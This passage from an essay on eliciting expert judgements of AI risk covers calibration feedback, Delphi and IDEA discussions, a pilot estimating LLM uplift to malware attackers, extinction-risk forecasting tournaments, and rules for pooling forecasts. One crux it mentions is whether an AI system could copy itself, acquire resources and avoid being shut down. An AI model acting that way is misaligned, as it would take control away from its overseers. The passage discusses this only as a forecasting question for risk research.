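The managers gave point forecasts, which are single numbers without intervals, so the study suggests that feedback may have improved the centre of their forecasts but doesn't measure spread. The study also had no comparison group, and the managers received several kinds of feedback at once. For an analyst eliciting distributions, the useful result is that professionals changed a long-standing habit after seeing their own record, though more than half of their adjustments were still upward.

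### Learning from an AI's probabilities

Seeing how certain someone else is may also affect people's confidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 online novices, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images, learning the true answer after each, then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without seeing the answers or any AI predictions.

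The AI was right about 94% of the time, and every participant saw its predictions in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only whether the AI classified the cell as a blast.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The root-mean-square gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The gap hardly changed in the other two groups, even though everyone had seen 100 true answers at the start.

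The likely reason is that the cautious probabilities suited the novices' ability. At the start, the novices classified about 70% of cells correctly, yet almost half of their probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. Such certainty is justified for a model that is right 94% of the time, but not for them. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts, and the group with the cautious AI did not get noticeably better than the others at telling which cells were hard to classify. As in the inflation experiments, people apparently became less confident in all their judgments.

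The experiment covered one visual task in one session, and it measured probabilities for single events rather than the width of intervals. It is still a reason to be careful about showing experts an AI's forecasts as a model to follow. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites work by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved towards the confidence of the AI assisting them. This worsened calibration for the majority, who were overconfident to begin with.

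### Practice before a scored elicitation

Some analysts include questions with known answers in an elicitation so that they can score the experts and give the best ones more weight. Feedback during these questions would make the score unreliable. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that experts who see every true value fall outside their 90% intervals may widen the next ones. The score is calculated on the assumption that each expert's answers are independent of one another, which would then be false. Cooke writes that the analyst wants experts "who do not need to learn from the elicitation".

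Suppose an expert's first five intervals all miss the true values, and the expert then widens the next five, which all contain them. The overall hit rate of 50% describes neither set of intervals. It would be a poor guide to the expert's accuracy on the questions that matter, because the expert will answer those with the wider intervals.

Practising on separate questions avoids this problem. The analyst can give feedback on the practice questions, then score the experts on new ones without revealing any answers until the end. The score measures how experts judge uncertainty after training, as they will in the real elicitation. But if the analyst stretches the experts' intervals to correct for overprecision, the amount of stretching should be based on the scored questions, because an amount based on untrained people would also correct for overprecision that the training had already removed.

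### Practice questions for AI risk

Weather forecasters, who learn outcomes quickly, can be very well calibrated. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's highest temperature. The actual temperature fell outside these intervals 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. Years of daily practice may explain this, although Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the instructions or the type of quantity may also have helped.

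Experts on AI risk get no such practice. Even for a common harm such as ransomware, the FBI publishes its loss figure only once a year, so an expert would need two decades to be scored on 20 forecasts. By then, the early forecasts would be weak evidence about the expert's current judgement or the AI systems in use.

Practice therefore has to use other questions. The quickest are about past figures that the experts haven't seen, such as reported losses from different kinds of cybercrime. The analyst can reveal the answers immediately, so an expert can give dozens of intervals in an afternoon. Questions about the results of completed but unpublished experiments are closer to the judgements that risk models require. For example, experts on biological risk could have usefully practised by estimating the success rates in the laboratory trial with novices before its results were published.

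Questions about the next few months test forecasting itself. They could cover AI benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue or the number of firms reporting ransomware attacks. Kelly and Mandel use the last of these as an example of an intelligence forecast. A mixture is better than a long list of benchmarks because benchmark scores tend to rise together.

Good calibration on short forecasts may not extend to long ones. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead in a production-planning game. Only 7% of outcomes fell outside the students' extreme quantiles at one day, but 24% did at two days and 32% at three. The students did not improve over the 17 days of the game. An analyst who wants forecasts for 2030 should therefore include practice questions with longer horizons. For example, the analyst could give experts data that stop several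 years ago and ask about a later year whose figure they don't know.

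## What happens when experts see one another's answers?

Experts can see one another's answers within minutes, long before outcomes can test their estimates of AI risk. This group feedback usually brings their best guesses closer together, though by very different amounts. In a small workshop on AI and malware, disagreement about one question almost vanished after five minutes of discussion. In two longer projects on AI and human extinction, the two sides remained far apart after weeks or months of debate. Less disagreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, because people can converge for bad reasons. In the few studies that measured people's certainty, it rose after group feedback.

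### Delphi and IDEA

The simplest way to get one answer from several experts is to have them talk until they agree. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues accept that such groups can share knowledge and correct misunderstandings, but warn that discussion often leads to overconfidence, more extreme views and groupthink.

The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart:

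1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator sends everyone the group's answers without names, ideally with the reasons for them.
3. The experts answer again, and the facilitator may repeat the cycle.

The Delphi method originally aimed at consensus, although many of its current users don't require experts to agree. Misunderstandings are harder to clear up because experts can't question one another directly. Hanea and colleagues mention a Delphi study of probability distributions that had long delays, possibly because the experts couldn't easily clarify their assumptions or the survey's details.

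The IDEA protocol, whose question formats an earlier section described, adds a discussion:

1. **Investigate:** the experts study the material, and each gives a first estimate without consulting the others.
2. **Discuss:** they see the group's estimates and talk about the differences, with a facilitator.
3. **Estimate:** each expert gives a second estimate anonymously.
4. **Aggregate:** the analyst combines the second estimates with a mathematical rule.

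The discussion is meant to share evidence and settle what the question means, not to produce agreement. Experts may reveal their first estimates when defending them, but nobody else knows whether they changed their minds afterwards. If they still disagree, the analyst reports the disagreement alongside the combined estimate.

### Why answers converge

Suppose ten experts give probabilities between 5% and 60%, and after a discussion they all give between 20% and 30%. One of them may have told the others about a study they hadn't read. Some may have misread the question and corrected themselves. Or they may have moved towards the majority to avoid standing out, or because they assumed that the majority knew better. The final numbers could be identical in all these cases, so an analyst needs other data to distinguish them:

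| Cause | What an analyst would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence | People who lacked the evidence move, and people who already had it don't. Separate groups that receive the same evidence move in the same direction. |
| Corrected misreading | A few people make large changes. They make the same changes if the analyst only rewords the question. |
| Conformity | People move towards whatever number the group gave, even without hearing a reason. They move less if their answers are secret, and separate groups settle on different numbers. |

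Experts' written reasons for their first and second answers help explain why they changed them, but people may not know or admit that they followed the group. A more reliable method would be to randomly assign experts to see only the others' numbers, see only their reasons, read a clearer version of the question, or answer again with no new information. The last condition matters because people may change their answers just from thinking for longer.

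### A pilot on AI and malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol in a SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group that had already used targeted emails to get into a large American company would then succeed in developing and deploying malware with help from an LLM.

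To describe how capable the LLM was, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity contest tasks. They chose five, which the fastest human teams had solved in seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the LLM could solve. They also received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated for attackers without an LLM.

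The online workshop lasted two hours. For each task, experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material and give a first estimate, five minutes for discussion, and 2.5 minutes to give a second estimate. The researchers split the experts into two groups and separated those from the same organisation.

The researchers invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend. Another two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The published answers come from seven people, only five of whom completed the last three tasks.

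On the easiest task, the first answers were 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 75%. The second answers were 25.5%, 25.5%, 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% and 30%. The range shrank from 50 percentage points to 4.5, while the median stayed at 28%. The average fell from 35% to 28%, almost entirely because one person went from 75% to 30%.

That person gave no written reason. A misreading seems likely, because 75% is a strange answer for an LLM that can solve only a seven-minute task, and it is also the chance that the attackers fail at the baseline. On the next task, the same person answered 25.1% before seeing the others' answers to it. Someone who had only been conforming to the group might have started high again. Conformity remains possible, though, because the person had just seen that everyone else was close to the baseline.

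The other six started within 10 points of one another and ended within 3.5. Those who wrote down reasons mostly thought the LLM would add little to the attackers' existing skills. Their convergence may therefore reflect real agreement, although three of the four people in one group settled on exactly 28%.

On the harder tasks, the two groups moved apart:

| Hardest task the LLM can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, first answers | Group A, second answers | Group B, first answers | Group B, second answers |
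|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an LLM that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that contest tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Group B also argued that few criminals know how to use an LLM effectively.

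The discussions may have created this split or only reinforced it. Before any discussion, two of Group B's three members gave lower estimates than everyone in Group A, so they may have been more sceptical from the start. But by the second task, after one short discussion, the groups' first answers no longer overlapped. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about how hard it was.

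The fourth task shows both effects. A member of Group A who had first said 40% moved to 55%, close to the 60% that the other two gave. This reduced disagreement within the group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 points. If the researchers had run only Group A, they would have seen three experts agree on 55–60% and had no sign that another group would settle on 33%. Running separate groups is a simple way to check whether agreement depends on which experts are in the group.

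Murray and colleagues concluded that the LLMs available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the attackers' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. For an LLM that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks, they put it at 40–65%. However, the five final answers for the hardest task in the workshop were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. All of these lie outside that range, which shows that averaging opposing views can produce an estimate that no expert holds.

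Some of the disagreement came from the question itself. The experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the LLM could solve the task reliably or just once, and Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making different assumptions about these points. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. More discussion could have settled what the question meant, but finding out whether contest tasks predict success with real malware requires evidence. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that directly measure how much LLMs help attackers.

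### Long debates about AI and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far more time and a reason to persuade one another. It ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts privately, then revised them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their reasoning.

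The organisers paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. They also used reciprocal scoring, because nobody could score forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. Accurate predictions of others' answers earned a higher score. This rewards people for understanding others' views without requiring them to agree.

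In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview from Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says that "persuasion was largely a wash". The median estimates of AI extinction risk did move closer together, but a large gap remained. The table also shows a later project by the same organisation:

| Probability by 2100 | Less worried group, first median | Final median | More worried group, first median | Final median |
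|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.38% | 6% | 3% |
| Later project: AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |

In the tournament, the gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters' median fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The experts' median was 12 times as high as the superforecasters' at the start and still eight times as high at the end. This ratio is the relevant measure for a risk model that multiplies probabilities. Karger cautions that the experts may have been responding to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters' arguments.

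Dropouts make such comparisons harder. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If experts who were more worried were also more likely to drop out, the median of those who remained would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Following the same people from the first stage to the last would avoid this problem.

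Participants who commented on the results blamed the format for some of the stubbornness. One waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comments at different times suited such complex questions and would have preferred calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds.

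In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that people sorting carefully through evidence should have changed their forecasts more. They suggest that people may look for confirmation of what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. This pattern fits their explanation, but someone could also sincerely believe that AI will be safe for years and very dangerous later.

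The later project tested whether better engagement would help. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

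Even so, the concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median hardly changed. Many participants who revised their forecasts gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. However, one reader objected that the sceptics' summary left out a central argument of the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right.

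The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk, and focused on those that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little from the question. The participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

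Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct.

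These participants had strong views before they arrived, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed. The malware experts were estimating something new to them and had a baseline to start from, so it is not surprising that their answers changed more in five minutes than these participants' did in eight weeks. The comparison also shows that how much people converge is a poor measure of how much evidence they have exchanged.

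Adversarial collaborations between academic researchers have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who answered described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which can be useful even if neither side gives up its theory.

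### Does seeing other answers improve accuracy?

The evidence on accuracy comes from questions whose answers later became known. Hanea and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within a year. They worked in groups of about ten and gave probabilities before and after discussion. Most participants' second estimates had better Brier scores than their first.

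Some of this improvement could come from convergence alone. The Brier score squares errors, so the average score of a group's members equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people give probabilities of 40%, 60% and 80% for an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. If all three move to 60%, their average score improves to 0.16, although the group's average forecast is still 60% and nobody has learned anything. To find out whether discussion adds information, an analyst should compare the score of the group's average forecast before and after it.

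The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so part of the gain may have come from people reconsidering their answers. Some evidence suggests that discussion itself helped. People who wrote more comments and shared or read more sources had clearly better scores, though diligent people may be both more active and more accurate. In a separate analysis of the same data, the researchers found that participants' answers were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before. If people had mostly copied one another, the correlation should have risen.

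Another team in that tournament, the Good Judgment Project, did have a comparison group of forecasters randomly assigned to work alone without training, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The project's best methods for combining forecasts beat the simple average of that group by 60%. This figure also reflects better recruitment, training and statistical methods, so it doesn't show how much teamwork contributed. But Hanea and colleagues report that the project, too, found that structured discussion improved performance.

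Seeing other people's numbers without their reasons may be less useful. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked students the same factual questions several times. Some students saw others' estimates between rounds, and a comparison group did not. Among the students who saw them, estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. Unlike participants in IDEA, these students did not discuss their estimates. Hanea and colleagues conclude from reviews of Delphi studies that answers often converge without becoming more accurate, and that feedback seems to work better when it includes the reasoning behind each answer.

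This evidence supports showing reasons as well as numbers, but it mostly concerns questions on which someone in the group could have useful information that the others had missed, such as a news article in the tournament on political events. Participants considering AI extinction had largely seen the same arguments and weighed them differently, so they had less new evidence to share.

### What happens to each person's spread?

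How much an expert should narrow their own distribution after seeing that others agree depends on whether the others have independent evidence. Suppose ten experts give the same median for a quantity, and the error of each has a standard deviation of 20. If r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the error of their average has a variance of

20² × (r + (1 − r)/10).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the standard deviation falls to 6.3, so each expert could justifiably state a much narrower distribution. If r is 0.8, perhaps because the experts all rely on the same few studies, the standard deviation falls only to 18. An expert who treats ten similar answers as ten independent pieces of evidence will then state a distribution that is much too narrow.

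Disagreement can be a reason to widen a distribution. An expert who learns that an equally informed colleague's interval doesn't overlap with theirs should doubt their own.

People seem to become more certain after seeing one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues found that students grew more confident after seeing others' estimates, even though the group had not become more accurate. In Hanea and colleagues' study, participants gave a lower and an upper bound around each probability, and these intervals were generally narrower after the discussion. Active participants did not have noticeably narrower intervals than others, so the researchers suspect that people narrowed their intervals because they saw other people's, not because of the discussion itself. People with narrower intervals were not reliably more accurate.

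These intervals are only a rough measure of spread. Each surrounds the probability of a single event, such as the release of a particular prisoner, which has no known true probability to check the interval against. No one can calculate a hit rate for the intervals, so the study can't show whether the narrower ones were overprecise.

The malware pilot and the two extinction projects can't resolve the question either, because their main results are probabilities of yes-or-no events, which have no separate width to measure. An analyst could find out by asking experts for quantiles of checkable quantities, such as reported losses, before and after they see the group's answers, and comparing the widths and hit rates. A comparison group that answers twice without feedback would show how much of any narrowing comes from seeing other experts' answers.

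## Are pooled judgements better calibrated than individual ones?

A pooled distribution combines several people's distributions into one by a stated rule. When experts' distributions are too narrow, averaging their probabilities usually gives a better-calibrated distribution than most of them gave alone, because their disagreement widens the average. If the experts are already well calibrated, the average is too wide. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the experts share.

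### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The linear pool averages probabilities. If F₁(x) to Fₙ(x) are the probabilities that n experts give to the quantity being at most x, the pool is

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x),

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, each is 1/n.

Quantile averaging works on the values instead. If Qᵢ(p) is expert i's quantile for probability p, the pooled quantile is

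Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p))/n.

An analyst with three quantiles from each expert simply averages the 5% quantiles, the medians and the 95% quantiles.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose two experts state normal distributions with a variance of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4:

| | Mean | Variance | 90% interval | Probability of a value from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
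| Expert A | 0 | 1 | −1.6 to 1.6 | 16% |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 16% |
| Linear pool | 2 | 5 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 16% |
| Quantile average | 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 68% |

The linear pool has two peaks, near 0 and 4. As in the first section's example, its variance is the experts' own variance (1) plus the variance of their means (4). The quantile average has a single peak at 2, a value that both experts consider unlikely. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the variance of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' distributions are. If Expert B's distribution were centred on 40, the linear pool would have a variance of 401, but the quantile average would still have a variance of 1.

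The linear pool makes sense if one of the experts may be right and the analyst can't tell which. Quantile averaging makes more sense if the experts agree on the evidence and the centres of their distributions differ only because of small random errors.

### What averaging does to calibration

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that a linear pool of well-calibrated experts is always less well calibrated than the experts themselves. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) found the same problem for probabilities of yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, gave a general proof, which also shows that the pooled distribution is too wide.

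The proof uses the quantile at which the true value falls in each expert's distribution. If an expert is calibrated, the true value is equally likely to fall at any quantile, so it falls below the 5% quantile 5% of the time. Its quantile in the linear pool is the average of its quantiles in the experts' distributions. For example, if it falls at one expert's 2% quantile and another's 40% quantile, it falls at the pool's 21% quantile. Averaging pulls the quantiles towards the middle, so the true value falls in the pool's tails too rarely, unless the experts always give the same distribution.

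For example, suppose a total is the sum of two independent parts, each normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One expert knows the first part and the other knows the second. Each centres a distribution on the part they know and adds a variance of 1 for the other part, so both are calibrated. Now suppose that they are overprecise instead, and state distributions only 0.41 times as wide. The hit rates of the 90% intervals are:

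| | Each expert | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated experts | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Overprecise experts | 50% | 83% | 66% |

When the experts are calibrated, both averages are too wide. An analyst who knew what each expert knew would add the two parts and get the exact total, but averaging can't combine knowledge this way. When the experts are overprecise, both averages improve calibration, and the linear pool improves it more. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this explains the linear pool's success in practice, where individual distributions are often too narrow.

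Hora also showed that pooling improved calibration in data from a large risk study. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the panel grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) made the case for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. On growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average performed better, even when the linear pool was already overconfident. This may be because economic forecasters share most of their data and rarely disagree as strongly as the two experts in the first example, so the centres of their distributions are close together and quantile averaging removes little disagreement.

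Analysts with enough past outcomes can adjust the width of an averaged distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a method that forms a linear pool, then reshapes its cumulative probabilities with a curve that can narrow or widen the distribution. They demonstrated such methods on temperatures at Seattle–Tacoma Airport and on share returns, both of which provide a new outcome every day. The curve can't be fitted this way for AI catastrophes because there are no outcomes to use.

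### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model is a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can state uncertainty well. It measures this with seed questions, the scored questions with known answers described earlier. The steps are:

1. Each expert gives quantiles, usually 5%, 50% and 95%, for the questions of interest and for at least ten or so seed questions.
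2. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score and an information score, and multiplies them.
3. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The others get weight in proportion to the product of their scores.
4. The analyst forms a linear pool with these weights.

The calibration score depends on where the true values fall. For a calibrated expert, 5% of them should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% between that and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above it. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄, the expected shares are p₁ to p₄ and there are N questions, the analyst calculates

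2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst looks up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For two imaginary experts and ten seed questions, it works out as follows:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
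|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 |

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers. Halving the width of an expert's 90% intervals roughly doubles the score. If Expert D's information score is 2 and Expert C's is 1, the products of their calibration and information scores are 0.028 and 0.68, so Expert C gets 96% of the weight. According to Cooke, calibration is meant to dominate. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow intervals.

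The model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) therefore recommends seed questions in the same format and, ideally, about figures from the same field that will be published soon after the elicitation. But analysts who needed estimates for a parasite that had only recently begun to infect a species of oyster had no data on that combination, so they asked about related parasites and oysters. Seed questions for AI catastrophes would have to be even less closely related to the questions of interest.

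### What 530 experts' answers show

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies that had used the classical model since 2006, in which 530 experts answered seed questions about 580 variables from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

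The pools were much better calibrated than individual experts. In Cooke's comparison of the 49 studies, equally weighted linear pools had calibration scores below 0.05 in only two studies and performance-weighted pools in three, while quantile averages did in 28. This is strong evidence that the linear pool corrects much of the experts' overprecision and that quantile averaging often doesn't.

The score is much worse at detecting pools that are too wide. If all ten true values fall inside a pool's 90% intervals, with five on each side of the median, the pool gets a calibration score of 0.55, which looks excellent. But a pool whose 90% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time in the long run would also usually get all ten inside. The linear pools in these studies could therefore be too wide, as one would expect from the theorems for panels with some well-calibrated members.

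The study's best-known figures, improvements of 65% and 46%, measure the accuracy of the pools' medians rather than their calibration. Cooke and colleagues compared each pool's median with the simple average of the experts' medians. For each variable, they divided the average's distance from the true value by the pooled median's distance from it. They left out ten variables for which the weighted pool's median was exactly right, because the ratio would have been infinite. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.65 for performance-weighted pools and 1.46 for equally weighted ones.

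A ratio of 1.65 means that the weighted pool's errors were typically 39% smaller than the benchmark's. The equally weighted pool's errors were 32% smaller. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians, and the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In an earlier draft, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reported improvements of 58% and 29%, which would give the weights a somewhat larger role. The comparison also favoured the weighted pool, because the analysts calculated its weights from the same questions they used to measure the errors.

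Averaging experts' medians does badly because a few very high answers can raise an average a lot but hardly move the median of a linear pool. For example, one seed question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200. The median of the experts' medians would also resist very high answers, but Cooke and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

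Extreme errors are common in these data. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that, across the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value, because of a few enormous misses. The mean error was 3.8 times the true value for the median of the equally weighted pool and 2.2 times for that of the weighted pool. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse, because it adds chances for an extreme answer, but improves calibration when experts give distributions.

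### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights that fit the seed questions may not suit the questions of interest, whose answers usually remain unknown. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised this problem and asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report honestly. Researchers usually test the weights by calculating them from some of the seed questions and using the others to compare the weighted pool with an equally weighted one.

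Colson and Cooke (2017) review the results in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for the weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

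Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time is biased against the weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score, so the expert gets more weight in the pool used to predict that question. They instead calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights did better on this test in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis.

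However, "better" here refers to the product of the calibration and information scores. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for the weighted pools and 0.54 for the equally weighted pools, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. The weighted pools had the higher combined score because they were more informative. There is therefore little reason to prefer them mainly for calibration, but an analyst who needs narrower distributions may accept a small loss of calibration.

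The tests also have little data. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them received all of the weight under some splits of the questions and none under others.

To avoid splitting the questions, Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ in how well they state uncertainty. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If real experts had no consistent skill either, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This shows that experts do differ, but not that ten questions can measure the differences well, or that the differences carry over to other kinds of question.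 In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophe, so even reliable weights might have changed the pooled estimate very little.

### Pooling single probabilities

For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives only one probability, and the choice of average can matter even more. In the project on AI catastrophe described in the previous section, the final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. A linear pool, which takes the arithmetic mean of the two, gives about 10%.

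The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). The analyst multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, a probability of 1.7%. The two averages of the same answers differ by a factor of six.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher answer. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. But the geometric mean of odds can give too much influence to a single very low answer. If one expert says the event is impossible, the pooled probability is zero no matter what the others say.

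The arithmetic mean is right when the two probabilities describe two possible situations and the analyst doesn't know which is real. If a ball comes from one of two equally likely urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 0.12%, the chance that it is red is about 10%. Someone who thinks that one group's picture of the world is correct, and that it is equally likely to be the concerned group's or the sceptics', should also say about 10%.

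The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the experts are judging the same evidence and their errors tend to be multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the judgements before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so everyone should multiply their odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds then gives 15% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 53% if the analyst pools first and 36% if the experts update first. To remove that difference, an analyst who pools after the update would have to shift weight towards the group that had thought the catastrophe more likely.

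Each justification only partly fits the dispute about AI. The groups had seen much the same arguments, which favours the geometric mean, but they disagreed about how the world works, which favours the arithmetic mean. Reporting only one of the two figures hides the fact that the choice of mean changes the result sixfold.

### Extremising

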